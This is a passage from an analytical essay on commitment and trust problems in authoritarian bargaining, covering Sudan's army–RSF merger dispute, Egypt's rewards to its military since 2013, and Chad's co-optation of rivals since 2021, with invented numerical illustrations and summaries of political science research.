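Fighting today is worth 0.45 × 80 = 36 to the RSF and 0.55 × 80 = 44 to the army. A peaceful split of 40 for the RSF and 60 for the army would be better for both. But the RSF would receive its 40 only after merging, when it could win just 0.15 × 80 = 12 by fighting. The army could then keep the peace by conceding only 12. Hemedti can work this out in advance, so he does better to fight now for 36 than to merge and receive 12.

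A generous offer from the army would not solve the problem either. After the merger, the army could get 0.85 × 80 = 68 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than 68. It could credibly offer the RSF at most 32, which is still below 36.

Powell states this as a general condition. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace. In the illustration, the army's value from fighting rises from 44 to 68, a shift of 24, and the surplus from peace is the 20 that war would destroy. If the merger had reduced the RSF's chance only to 0.25, the shift would have been 16. The army could then credibly have offered up to 40, and peace would have been possible, although the army would still have needed to concede only 20.

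Powell applies the same reasoning to surprise attacks. A side that keeps talking gives its opponent a chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Suppose that whichever force attacks first in Khartoum raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The RSF could then expect 0.60 × 80 = 48 from attacking, and the army 0.70 × 80 = 56. Together they would demand 104 to stay peaceful, but there is only 100 to divide. With both forces deployed in the same city, either commander could have had a reason to attack even if he would have preferred a deal, so knowing who fired first would not show who wanted the war.

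Applying the theory to Sudan raises a serious difficulty. Powell's basic model treats the shift in power as something that happens to both sides, like uneven economic growth, but the merger was a proposal that the army could have softened. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs which finds that a side choosing its own build-up will hold back if its rival can see it, because it knows the build-up would provoke an attack. On their account, preventive war also requires uncertainty about what the stronger side is doing. The merger talks were fairly public, so the army should have accepted a slower merger if it wanted to avoid war.

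Perhaps Burhan thought that Hemedti was bluffing, or expected to win quickly if he was not. Such misjudgements could explain how the war began, but they explain less well why it is now in its fourth year. Powell cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination.

### Exchanging the risk of a coup for the risk of civil war

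Burhan also had a reason to be impatient, because a deputy with his own army can overthrow the man above him. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler, 2011) argues that a commitment problem between allies who jointly control a state's armed forces leads rulers to push out the most dangerous partners before they can act. This makes a coup less likely, because the excluded group loses its position inside the government. But the group keeps its grievance and often its fighters, so the risk of civil war rises.

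Trying to prevent a coup can also provoke one. According to a PRIO note on Roessler's 2016 book, the same commitment problem leads members of a ruling coalition to build personal networks inside the security services. Each partner who sees a rival's network growing has more reason to build his own, or to strike before the rival's network is ready.

Roessler tested the argument on sub-Saharan Africa by combining an existing dataset on which ethnic groups held power with his own data on the ethnicity of people who took part in coups and rebellions. He found that excluding a group replaced coup risk with civil war risk. Rulers were also significantly more likely to exclude the people who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, these former co-conspirators and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to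 rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

Some of that sixteenfold difference may arise because rulers have a strong reason to purge allies they see preparing to rebel, and those allies would probably have rebelled anyway. Sudan also fits the pattern imperfectly, because Burhan had not expelled Hemedti from the government when the war began, and the fighting started in the capital instead of a distant province. Still, the merger would have taken away the armed force that made Hemedti a partner, and it gave him far more warning than Nayif had in Iraq.

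Rulers who protect themselves against coups may be less able to defeat the rebellions that follow. The political scientist Jonathan Powell argues in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) that these rulers tend to strengthen the units that guard against coups and neglect the regular forces that have to fight rebels.

Keeping a partner inside the government is also dangerous. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) points out that a real power-sharing deal gives the other side more ability to use force as well as a share of the benefits. In his model, both sides might gain if the strengthened partner could promise never to use all of his new power. Because he cannot, a ruler may choose to fight while he is strong rather than bargain later from a weaker position. Paine's example is a 1979 agreement in Chad that divided the top posts among the main warring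 parties and planned to merge their forces. Before they merged, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he had won by 1982. Using Roessler's data, Paine separately finds that African ethnic groups with powerful positions in central government were 2.2 times more likely than excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

On this view, the ten-year merger Hemedti wanted would have left Burhan with an armed rival in the government, while a two-year merger would have left Hemedti defenceless almost at once. Paine also finds that giving a partner more power can protect a deal, much as Myerson's strong court does. The RSF's separate command gave Hemedti this protection, so the merger threatened him directly.

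### A slower merger or an outside guarantor

A flawless adviser might have started with the timetable. In the earlier illustration, the RSF receives nothing until it has merged. Suppose instead that the state yields 100 a year, the discount factor is again 0.9, and the RSF's chance of winning falls evenly from 0.45 to 0.15 over the course of the merger. Fighting now is worth 36 a year indefinitely, or 360 in present value. If the RSF waits a year, it gets that year's payment and can then fight with a slightly lower chance of winning. The table shows how much the army would have to pay the RSF in the first year to make waiting worthwhile, if the army concedes only the minimum afterwards.

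| Length of the merger | RSF's chance of winning after one year | Payment needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 252 |
| 2 years | 30% | 144 |
| 5 years | 39% | 79 |
| 10 years | 42% | 58 |

The army can offer at most 100, so a merger over one or two years fails, but one over five or ten could work. With these invented numbers, the compromise Perthes proposed was feasible, and the two generals might have considered it more carefully with better advice.

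However, the arrangement would have required a great deal of trust. Burhan would have had to give his rival Hemedti most of the state's revenue in the first year and trust him not to spend it on weapons. Hemedti would have had to trust the army to keep to the schedule as he grew weaker. The dispute over command mattered for the same reason. If RSF units had begun taking orders from the army on the first day, Hemedti might have lost most of his power at once, even under a gradual timetable.

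An adviser could also have warned both men how destructive the war would be. If they had expected it to destroy 40 instead of 20, fighting would have been worth only 27 to the RSF, and the army could credibly have offered up to 49 after the merger, leaving plenty of room for a deal. But the army would have needed to concede only 9, so Hemedti would still have had to rely on its goodwill.

The problem in the illustration would have disappeared if an outside power could have guaranteed the RSF its 40 after the merger. Nobody in Khartoum could give that guarantee. The UN's earlier peacekeeping force in Darfur had more than 20,000 peacekeepers at its peak, but its mandate ended in December 2020. The mission that Perthes led had no mandate to protect anyone physically, and its 2023 plan provided for up to 28 military observers. Perthes concludes no UN political mission can stop two armies intent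 on fighting unless major powers use their own economic and political influence. Kurtz believes foreign governments could have pressed the generals harder, but he warns that another deal giving the security forces a role in politics would probably lead to more violence.

Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power-sharing lasts when each side is strong enough to threaten the other, and they doubt that outside mediation usually holds such partnerships together. Burhan and Hemedti were roughly balanced in this way from 2019 onwards, and the merger would have ended that balance. A guarantor, whether a foreign government or some future software system, would have had to protect Hemedti from the army for years after he had given up the means to protect himself. Trust was therefore a tighter limit than strategy in Sudan, although better judgement about the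 timetable and the harm a war would do might have given the two men more time to find a way around it.

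## Egypt since 2013: rewarding the army

Egypt's new ruler came from the country's only army. On 3 July 2013 General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the defence minister, removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. Sisi became president the following year. The high command had taken over from Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, so the army had ended two presidencies in under thirty months. Morsi had tried to protect himself in August 2012 by dismissing the previous defence minister and the chief of staff, and had appointed Sisi as the new minister.

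Selectorate theory predicts that a leader who mainly fears a mass revolt will widen his coalition, while one who mainly fears a coup will shrink it (Smith 2022). Sisi had reason to fear both, since huge crowds had demanded the departure of Mubarak and later Morsi, but soldiers took power each time. He suppressed the Brotherhood and most street protest, and relied on the officer corps.

### What the officers received

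Some of the rewards were written into law. The 2014 constitution lists the military budget as a single figure in the state budget, so the public cannot see how the army divides it. It allows military courts to try civilians for certain offences. For two presidential terms, it also required the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a body of senior commanders, to approve the choice of defence minister, and amendments in 2019 made that requirement permanent. A 2018 law shields senior officers named by the president from prosecution for acts committed between the coup and January 2016, when a new parliament first sat, unless the Supreme Council consents. That period includes 14 August 2013, when security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo.

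Other rewards are financial. The government has raised military pensions several times since the coup. The army's engineers have supervised large public works, including the widening of the Suez Canal, for which the state raised 64 billion Egyptian pounds from the public in September 2014. The army also controls much of the country's desert land, and a 2015 presidential decree allowed its land agency to form companies with private and foreign investors.

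The military also has factories. In a paper on Egypt and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Sayigh, a scholar at the Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut, counts around twenty military companies belonging to the Ministry of Military Production and another dozen or so belonging to the Arab Organization for Industrialization, a state arms manufacturer. The defence ministry also has companies. According to Democracy Digest, the military's business now ranges from infrastructure and steel to consumer goods.

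### Known sums and guesses

Very few of these rewards have a reliable monetary value. The canal project raised a documented 64 billion pounds, but most of it paid for dredging and private contractors. Nobody outside the state knows how much reached the army as profit, let alone individual officers.

Estimates of the size of the whole military economy vary widely. Sisi said in December 2016 that it amounted to between 1.5 and 2 percent of national output, while popular guesses run as high as half. The fullest independent study, *Owners of the Republic* (2019), also by Sayigh, concludes that the military's share is far smaller than most people believe. The New Arab's *Egyptian army's cheap tricks*, a review of the study, adds that the regime's critics overestimate the army's economic weight and underestimate the harm the army does to the way the economy works.

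That harm matters for the argument about payment because a private good can take much more from the country than it gives its recipients. Carnegie Middle East Center's *Implications of Egypt's Military Economy* (2020) attributes part of Egypt's weak development to the army's role and warns of a new ruling class of officers. It also describes the expansion as politically motivated, meant to push aside businessmen tied to the government that Sisi overthrew. If so, the companies both rewarded friends and took income from possible enemies.

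Egypt's foreign creditors want the army to play a smaller role in the economy. In December 2022 the IMF approved a loan of about $3 billion, which it raised to about $8 billion in March 2024. The government agreed to withdraw from some industries and to treat state, military and private firms alike. Progress has been slow. In 2020 the government had announced plans to sell shares in two military companies, the fuel retailer Wataniya and the bottled-water producer Safi, but by mid-2025 it had completed neither sale. In July 2025 the IMF postponed one review of the loan and merged it with the next, saying that Egypt needed more time, particularly to reduce the state's role in the economy.

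Sisi has in effect made conflicting promises about the same companies to the officers, who expect to keep them, and to the IMF, which expects the state to sell some. The delays in selling could mean that the officers have a veto or that Sisi never meant to sell, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Paying an army without making it stronger

An army is a difficult member of a ruling coalition because it can use the resources a ruler gives it against him. Leon (2014), in *Soldiers or politicians?*, models a state with weak institutions, where higher military spending makes victory in war more likely but also makes coups more likely to succeed. The ruler in the model can avoid coups by strengthening institutions, but this limits the income he can take for himself.

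The form of the payment matters too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running the state after a coup would bring the officers 80 a year, and that a coup has a 20 percent chance of success. Leaving aside the punishment for failure, an attempt is worth 16 a year to them, so a ruler whose word they trusted completely could keep them loyal by paying that amount.

If he pays with a yearly grant, they have to worry that it will stop. Say they see an 80 percent chance that the grant will continue from one year to the next, and expect to be too weak to retaliate once it stops. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a lasting 16 a year is worth 160 today, so the grant must be at least 160 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 44.8 a year to match that.

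He could instead hand over land and factories that the army runs itself. The officers then need not believe in next year's grant, because the income is already in their hands. This makes the assets a commitment device. But an army with its own income, workforce and contractors depends less on the treasury, and a coup may become easier. If every 1 of yearly income adds k percentage points to the chance of success, the income A has to satisfy

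A ≥ 80 × (0.20 + kA/100), which gives A ≥ 16 / (1 − 0.8k).

| Points added to a coup's chance by each 1 of income (k) | Income the army must receive | Resulting chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 100% |

For most of the table, the ruler gives up less by handing over assets than the 44.8 that a doubtful grant would require. Once k passes about 0.8, the ruler gives up less with the grant, and at k = 1 the ruler has to give the army everything it could have taken by force.

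Egypt is hard to place in the table. A cement plant doesn't give the army more tanks, and officers with a business to protect may fear disorder more than officers who live on their salaries. But Democracy Digest reports Sayigh's view that the 2013 takeover turned the military into an autonomous actor, able to reshape markets and influence government policy. Such an organisation would be harder for any president to dismiss or deprive of funds.

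### Replacing the men at the top

Sisi has been generous to the army as an institution, which owns the companies, but he has kept its individual leaders replaceable. The commander of a tank division holds his post only as long as the president leaves him there.

When Sisi left the defence ministry in 2014 to run for president, Sedki Sobhi became minister and Mahmoud Hegazy, whose daughter is married to one of Sisi's sons, became chief of staff. Sisi replaced Hegazy in October 2017. In June 2018 he replaced Sobhi with Mohamed Zaki, who had commanded the presidential guard at the time of the coup, and in July 2024 he replaced both Zaki and the chief of staff. The Supreme Council's right to approve a minister did not prevent Sobhi's removal. The president has a large say in which officers reach the council, so its veto constrains him only if they are willing to use it.

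Like al-Bakr in Iraq, Sisi removed men who had been close to the seizure, but quietly and mostly after several years. He was harsher with officers who wanted his job. Sami Anan, the chief of staff whom Morsi had dismissed, announced in January 2018 that he would stand for president, and the army arrested him within days. The immunity law, passed that summer, keeps the officers it protects on call for life, which also prevents them from running for office.

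A commander in Cairo can therefore be fairly sure that the army will keep its companies, but much less sure that he will keep his command. This turnover may suit a ruler, because each removal opens a post for somebody lower down, and a general who might lead a coup has had little time to build a following. But it also means that Sisi's promises are worth least to the men best placed to overthrow him. Morsi's experience shows the other risk, that a replacement may turn out worse for the ruler than the man he replaced.

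### Military budgets after other coups

If new rulers generally have to buy off soldiers, military spending should rise after coups. Testing this requires an estimate of what a country would have spent without a coup. *Coups d'état and Defense Spending* (Bove and Nisticò 2014) makes that estimate with a method called synthetic control. It compares each country that had a coup with a weighted average of countries that did not, with the weights chosen so that the average resembles the country in the ten years before its coup. For Chile, which had a coup in 1973, the average is about 28 percent Canada, 23 percent Malaysia, 22 percent Sri Lanka and 16 percent Spain, and most of the rest is Gabon. Over those ten years, Chile spent 2.070 percent of its output on defence, and the weighted average was 2.068 percent. From 1973 to 1980, Chile spent on average 1.7 percentage points more than the weighted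 average.

Bove and Nisticò did this for 20 successful and 20 failed coups. They conclude that success generally brings a large increase in military spending and failure a smaller one. Their results for individual countries are more mixed. Spending rose after 11 of the successful coups and fell after 9, with the same split for failed coups. The largest average increases after successful coups were in Argentina and Chad, at about 1.8 points each. The largest fall was in Portugal, where officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974 and the country became a democracy. Its military spending ran 2.9 points below that of its double.

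A simple average of the 20 estimates gives a rise of about 0.25 points after successful coups and 0.28 after failed ones. Without Zambia and Morocco, the average for failed coups drops to about 0.05. Successful coups change budgets more, by almost a full point up or down, compared with about half a point for failed ones. But a coup alone is a poor predictor of whether soldiers will get more money.

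Bove and Nisticò explain many of the decreases in military spending by democratisation, which fits Portugal and Paraguay but not Pakistan, where a general took power in 1999 and spending then fell faster than before. They call that result unexpected. They include only coups with no other coup in the following eight years, so their sample omits rulers whose payments failed to prevent a quick countercoup. They also measure defence spending as a share of output, which would not capture profits from military companies or the value of land. Egypt's coup came after their data end, but this kind of study would have missed much of what its officers gained anyway.

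Bove and Nisticò report that Leon, too, finds larger increases in military spending after successful coups than after failed ones, and that low military spending makes coups more likely. In his data, which cover 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, an increase of one standard deviation in military spending is associated with a fall in the probability of a coup from 18 to 8 percent (Econlib 2016). This seems at odds with his model of stronger armies, but the two can both hold if well-paid officers attempt fewer coups and succeed more often when they do try. The statistics also don't show whether the officers were content with the money or took it as a sign of how much the government feared them.

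Rulers who survive a coup attempt can concentrate power at the expense of their own coalition instead of paying the army. Using data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, Timoneda finds that rulers do this quickly after a failed coup. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil war do not have this effect. A failed coup reveals who was disloyal and gives the ruler a reason to act against them, which may be part of why failed coups change budgets less.

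### Testing the theory of payment

According to selectorate theory, rulers with small coalitions reward their supporters with private goods, as Sisi appears to have done. *The Logic of Political Survival* supported the theory with regressions covering many countries, but critics soon challenged them.

The problem was how to separate the size of the winning coalition, W, from democracy in general, because the two correlate at about 0.8. The book's solution was to regress democracy on W and S, the size of the selectorate, keep only the part of democracy that they could not explain (the residual), and use that as the control. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, show that this defeats the purpose. In the simplest case, suppose that an outcome y really depends on both:

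y = β₀ + β_w W + β_d D + error,

where D is democracy. If D rises by γ for each unit of W, then replacing D with its residual turns the estimated effect of W into β_w + γβ_d. W gets the credit for everything it shares with democracy, just as it would if democracy were missing from the equation.

In the regression on national savings, the book reported an effect of 12.64 for W. Its treatment of democracy had lowered the figure by 7.82, and its treatment of income had raised it by 23.04. Without these distortions, the effect is −2.58, too small to distinguish from zero. Clarke and Stone found that 28 of 70 results lost statistical significance and another 5 changed sign while staying significant. The method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

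The theory's founders conceded the statistical point. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) ran new tests without the faulty method and with controls for other elements of democracy. W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more than the other elements of democracy did.

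The new tests restore much of the case for coalition size, but the 31 outcomes, such as health and schooling, rise and fall together, so they are not 31 separate confirmations. The dispute is also partly about causes, which this kind of regression cannot settle. If a large coalition is what makes a democracy work, controlling for democracy hides some of the coalition's effect. Leaving out a free press or public attitudes overstates that effect if they are what produce the outcomes.

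For a ruler like Sisi, the measurement of W and S is the more serious weakness. The original measure gives a country a quarter of a point for each of four features, such as civilian rule and open competition for the top office. Because it doesn't count supporters, a dictator who depends on 50 generals can get the same score as one who depends on 5,000 party members. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that the two concepts themselves are much use where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016) instead build measures of S and W from ethnic groups' access to power. These measures are closer to actual groups of supporters, but they would reveal little about Egypt, where the division between insiders and outsiders is not mainly ethnic.

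In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the theory's founders, construct a new measure of W from V-Dem, a project that rates political institutions in detail. They compare it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of policy. A better index may well predict budgets and schooling, but it would not show whether a particular general expects to keep his post, and the theory's account of loyalty depends on that expectation.

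Egypt is a hard case for that account because its officers as a group had little reason to fear exclusion by the next ruler. An individual general could lose everything, but the army stayed at the centre of the state in both 2011 and 2013, and no ruler could easily leave it out of a coalition. Sisi therefore had less to threaten it with than the theory implies, and more reason to reward it.

### The right payment or a believable one

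Sisi has stayed in power since 2014, so the question is whether a lack of strategy or a lack of trust explains the burden of rewarding the army. A flawless adviser could have reduced that burden somewhat, perhaps by telling him which contracts the officers valued most or by finding rewards that did less damage to private business. But Sisi probably had more of this knowledge than most rulers do, because he had run military intelligence before he became minister and knew the officer corps from the inside.

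Enforceable promises would have changed more. If an outside power could have permanently guaranteed the officers' pay, pensions and immunity, the army would have had less need of its own companies, and Sisi could have sold them to satisfy the IMF. A guarantee against a coup would have let him leave capable commanders in their posts. A ruling party may be a partial substitute for such guarantees. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, argues that autocracies run by a party are more stable than military ones, even though all dictators want to stay in office and take as much income as they can. A party can offer its members a career that does not depend on the dictator's goodwill. Mubarak's ruling party did not save him, and Sisi has not built a comparable one.

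The rewards may have had little to do with either limit, strategy or trust. Officers who have just taken over a state may award themselves land and contracts because nobody can stop them, and many of Sisi's colleagues feared the Brotherhood enough to support him without being rewarded. The size of the rewards cannot settle this, since the accounts would look the same whether the officers were being bribed or helping themselves. The form of the rewards is better evidence for a trust problem. Officers certain of Sisi's goodwill would have had little need for a veto written into the constitution or an immunity law. Sisi also kept changing the commanders, which he would have had little reason to do if he had been certain of the officers' goodwill.

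## Chad since 2021: bringing rivals into government

Sisi rewarded the army that had put him in power. Rulers can also offer rivals posts, seats or money in return for ending their opposition, which political scientists call co-optation. Mahamat Déby of Chad has done this on a large scale. His father, Idriss Déby, seized power in 1990 and ruled until April 2021, when he died fighting rebels. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament should have taken over, but a group of generals instead put the 37-year-old Mahamat at the head of a fifteen-member military council, which suspended the constitution.

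### Posts for almost everyone

The council began by opening up politics. According to Crisis Group's *Getting Chad's Transition on Track* (2021), it lifted a decades-old ban on protest marches, let the opposition movement Les Transformateurs become a party, and formed a 40-member cabinet that included opposition politicians. The old ruling party got fewer than half the ministries. The speaker whom the generals had passed over became that party's secretary general. A committee appointed by the council then chose the 93 members of an interim parliament.

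Déby also promised the African Union that no member of the council would stand for president, but the council did not write this into its transitional charter. The main rebel group, the Front for Change and Concord in Chad (FACT), had led the offensive in which his father died. It wanted Déby to publicly rule out standing. In August 2022 FACT refused to sign a peace deal in Doha, as Africanews' *Chad military govt agrees to launch peace talks with opposition* (2022) reported.

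Most of the other groups did sign. Lacher (2022), in *Chad's Crisis-Prone Transition*, counts 43 signatories among the 52 groups at the talks, but few of them had any fighters, and some had travelled to Qatar from Chad's capital. The only two groups with notable firepower, one of them FACT, did not sign. The government had rejected their more substantial demands, including army reform to end the dominance of the Zaghawa, Déby's ethnic group.

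A national dialogue of about 1,400 people followed. In October 2022 its organisers announced, without a vote, that the transition would last two more years, that Déby would be interim president, and that he could stand for election after all. Four leaders who had signed in Doha became ministers, and Saleh Kebzabo, an opposition veteran, became prime minister. The same Zaghawa officers still ran the army and the security services.

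Africa Center's *A Crucial Moment in Chad's Transition* criticised the junta's plans for the dialogue because they appeased armed opponents and left out people who wanted civilian rule. Some of those left out protested on 20 October, and security forces fired on them. Estimates of the dead range from 60 to 200, according to an editorial in allAfrica's *Tchad* (2026).

### Succès Masra

Succès Masra, an economist who founded Les Transformateurs in 2018, was the most popular civilian opponent. Western diplomats had tried to get him appointed prime minister in October 2022. Lacher blames their failure on Masra's far-reaching demands and on hardliners around Déby. After the shootings, Masra fled abroad.

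Félix Tshisekedi, the president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, brokered Masra's return. The agreement, signed in Kinshasa on 31 October 2023, was supposed to let opposition parties work in safety. Yaya Dillo, another opposition leader, called it a fool's bargain, partly because it protected those responsible for the killings of 20 October 2022. Masra then supported Déby's new constitution in a referendum, and on 1 January 2024 he became prime minister. Dillo died that February when security forces attacked his party's headquarters.

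Masra then ran against Déby in the presidential election of May 2024 and drew large crowds. The official count gave him 18.53 percent of the vote, and he accused the authorities of fraud. He resigned after less than five months in office.

Police arrested him on 16 May 2025, two days after 42 people died in fighting between herders and farmers in the south-west. In August a court sentenced him to 20 years for complicity in murder and spreading hatred. Human Rights Watch's *Chad* (2026) calls the charges "trumped-up". The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in May 2026. It had dissolved the main opposition coalition a month earlier, and eight of the coalition's leaders received eight-year sentences for planning a protest march.

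Déby pardoned all nine on 14 August 2026. The presidency said Masra had asked for a pardon through his lawyers (Guinee360's *Tchad : l'opposant et ex Premier ministre Succès Masra bénéficie d'une grâce présidentielle* (2026)). According to Sahel Intelligence's *Tchad : Succès Masra et huit opposants libérés après une grâce présidentielle*, the other eight say the authorities asked them to drop their appeals, and all but one agreed. The pardon left their convictions in place, so none can run for office.

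Masra immediately offered to join the government, saying his party was available "from tomorrow morning". Within hours, Déby publicly renewed his confidence in the sitting prime minister, Allah Maye Halina (Alwihda Info's *Tchad : le Président ferme la porte à un retour immédiat* (2026)). In October Masra left the country for medical treatment, Africanews' *Chad* (2026) reported. On 25 November Déby again endorsed Halina's team, according to Agence Afrique. A constitutional revision of October 2025 allows Déby to seek any number of seven-year terms.

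### What a seat is worth

The political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argued in 2006 that dictators create legislatures to win over groups that might otherwise rebel. The ruler decides who may enter. Members can state their demands without appearing to resist him, and the two sides can bargain out of public view and give the result legal form. The groups get some influence over policy in return for not rebelling. Lacher notes that co-optation in Chad also splits parties and rebel groups and makes their leaders look as if they can be bought.

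Magaloni objects in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that nothing prevents the ruler from ignoring a rival who has taken his seat and given up on rebelling. In her model, a rival first decides whether to build a subversive organisation, the ruler then decides whether to pay him, and the rival then decides whether to rebel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that national office is worth 100. Building an organisation costs the rival 5 and lets him take 10 of that 100, perhaps by taxing a remote region. Rebelling costs another 10 and has a 30 percent chance of success. Rebellion is worth 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 to him, and keeping his organisation without rebelling is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If the ruler paid him 8, these would rise to 23 and 13. He would rebel either way, so the ruler doesn't pay him. A rival who builds no organisation is harmless, so the ruler doesn't pay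 him either, and he gets 0.

In the model, the payment comes before the rival chooses whether to rebel. A minister's salary stops if he rebels, so a post has an advantage over a lump sum, but only if the ruler keeps paying him after he disarms.

Magaloni's solution is a lasting ruling party that controls appointments, so that recruits have a good chance of a post later. Suppose a post is worth 4 a year, and a recruit has a chance n of holding one in any year from next year on. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, joining is worth n × 4 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 36n. Rebellion is worth 15, so joining is better if n is above about 42 percent.

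Some coup leaders create such a party only after taking power. Magaloni cites the political scientist Barbara Geddes's finding that they do this to gain civilian allies. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz also argue that the new party gives a ruler a counterweight to the officers who installed him. But Magaloni doesn't count a regime as a party autocracy if the armed forces still control the main posts, as they did in Chad during the transition. Recruits there depended on Déby and his generals, and no party could guarantee their careers.

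### Learning from earlier recruits

A rival cannot observe n directly, but he can watch what happens to people who accepted earlier offers. Suppose he thinks the ruler is equally likely to be a keeper, who has a place for any given recruit 80 percent of the time, or a discarder, who has one only 30 percent of the time. Each recruit he sees discarded makes it more likely that the ruler is a discarder.

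| Recruits seen discarded | Belief that the ruler is a keeper | Expected chance of a post (n) | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 19.8 |
| 1 | 22% | 41% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 8% | 34% | 12.2 |

In this example, one discarded recruit is enough to make rebellion the better choice, but only for a rival who could plausibly win. For a rival with no territory and a 10 percent chance of success, rebelling would be worth 10 − 5 − 10 = −5, so he would do better to join however little he trusted the ruler.

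Masra may have offered to work with the man who had imprisoned him because he had few other options. He commanded no soldiers, could not run for office, and had already tried exile. The 2022 crackdown had probably weakened his position in the same way, since he accepted the post of prime minister about a year after his own demands had helped to block his appointment. Repression can therefore make a rival easier to recruit while giving him less reason to believe what the ruler tells him.

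Discarded recruits can also come back. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, by Baturo and Olar (2026), describes how President Mobutu of Zaire had his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, arrested and sentenced to death in 1977, then reappointed him in 1979. Mobutu's ministers could lose their posts at any time, but they knew they might return. If Déby had brought Masra back into government in August 2026, other rivals might have concluded that they could return too.

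### Cabinet changes and coups

Ministers already in the cabinet can learn from their colleagues' treatment in the same way. Baturo and Olar studied 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In an average year, 22 percent of ministers left the cabinet for good, which they call dismissals, and 18 percent moved to another post or returned after an absence, which they call reshuffles.

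With factors such as income, protest and regime type accounted for, a leader's estimated risk of losing office in a given year rises from 6.5 percent at the lowest rate of ministerial dismissals to about 23.5 percent at the highest. The risk falls from 12 to 4 percent between the lowest and highest rates of reshuffles. Dismissing the whole cabinet instead of nobody increases the likelihood of a coup attempt by about 4.5 percentage points, so dismissing an extra fifth of the ministers would add only about one point. Reshuffles have no clear effect on the likelihood of a coup attempt.

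Baturo and Olar argue that frequent dismissals lead the remaining ministers to expect their own, which gives them a reason to act first. In Niger in July 2023, President Bazoum decided to dismiss the head of his guard, who overthrew him two days later. Officials who are moved to new posts keep a stake in the regime but lose the networks they built in their old jobs. A Gabonese prime minister who received no significant post after his dismissal left the ruling party and ran against the president. His predecessor and successor both got new positions, and neither defected.

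The main exception is the period after a failed coup, when dismissals no longer appear to harm the ruler. This fits Timoneda's finding that rulers concentrate power quickly after surviving a coup attempt, though it may also mean that colleagues treat dismissing known plotters as a special case.

The study's method of counting returning ministers could bias it towards reshuffles. Colleagues cannot know at the time that a dismissed minister will return, and a ruler who lasts longer has more time to bring people back. Baturo and Olar report that the main findings hold if they count every exit as a dismissal.

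### Cause or symptom

The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky has questioned whether institutions such as legislatures and parties keep dictators in power. If a ruler creates them because of the threats he faces or the strength he already has, those conditions may explain both the institutions and his survival. Anne Meng similarly argues that only rulers who start out weak have to give allies real positions.

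The resulting error could go in either direction. If threatened rulers create the most legislatures, legislatures will look less useful than they are, because they will be common where rulers were already likely to fall. They will look more useful than they are if only secure rulers tolerate them. Magaloni acknowledges that her theory explains what parties do for a ruler but not where successful parties come from.

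Baturo and Olar accept that broad measures of institutions tend to reflect a dictator's strength, which is one reason they study personnel decisions instead. They find that several signs of strength, such as having founded the nation or led a revolutionary regime, do not predict how often a ruler dismisses or reshuffles ministers. Their results hold when they compare years within the same country. They also find that neither dismissals nor reshuffles predict whether a ruler dies of natural causes, as they might if some hidden difference between rulers explained the results.

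This is a good answer to the claim that cabinet management only reflects lasting strength, but it is less convincing against short-term suspicion. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may dismiss ministers just before it goes ahead, and no dataset records the rumours. Baturo and Olar acknowledge that they cannot prove causation.

Force may explain Déby's hold on power better than the cabinets and councils do. Lacher attributes his comfortable position in 2022 mainly to French troops and to the rebels' lack of foreign support. In 2019, French jets bombed a rebel column that the Chadian army hesitated to fight, and in 2021 France provided intelligence and logistics against FACT. Déby has remained in power since French forces left Chad in January 2025, so French protection cannot explain everything. By then, however, he had won an election and faced a divided opposition.

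### Staying in power without being believed

A flawless adviser could have saved Déby some money and a few ministries by telling him which groups in Doha had no fighters, but it could not have given him much more to offer. Lacher reports that the generals distrusted the recruitment of former opponents, and that each new recruit had to share the same state revenue with people who already held posts. Déby's coalition needed to see that he would protect its power, which limited what he could promise anyone else.

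If an outside power had enforced every promise, FACT might have signed and Masra might have stayed out of prison. But Déby would also have had to keep his promise to the African Union, and he could not have run for president. He gave up some credibility to become president, and his army was strong enough that he could manage without the rivals who refused to believe him. Lack of trust therefore limited whom he could recruit much more than it affected whether he survived.

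That could matter more if he one day needs a rival who has soldiers. The rival would know that Masra signed an agreement brokered by a foreign president and held the second-highest office in the government, and that police arrested him within nineteen months of signing.

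## Tunisia since 2021: the order in which institutions were taken over

Unlike Déby, who brought many of his rivals into government, Kais Saied of Tunisia mostly kept his out and took over the institutions they could have used to stop him. Saied had taught constitutional law and had no party when voters elected him president in 2019. On 25 July 2021 he suspended parliament, and within a year he had replaced the body that governed the courts, reshaped the electoral commission and brought in a new constitution. This was a self-coup, since he already held office lawfully.

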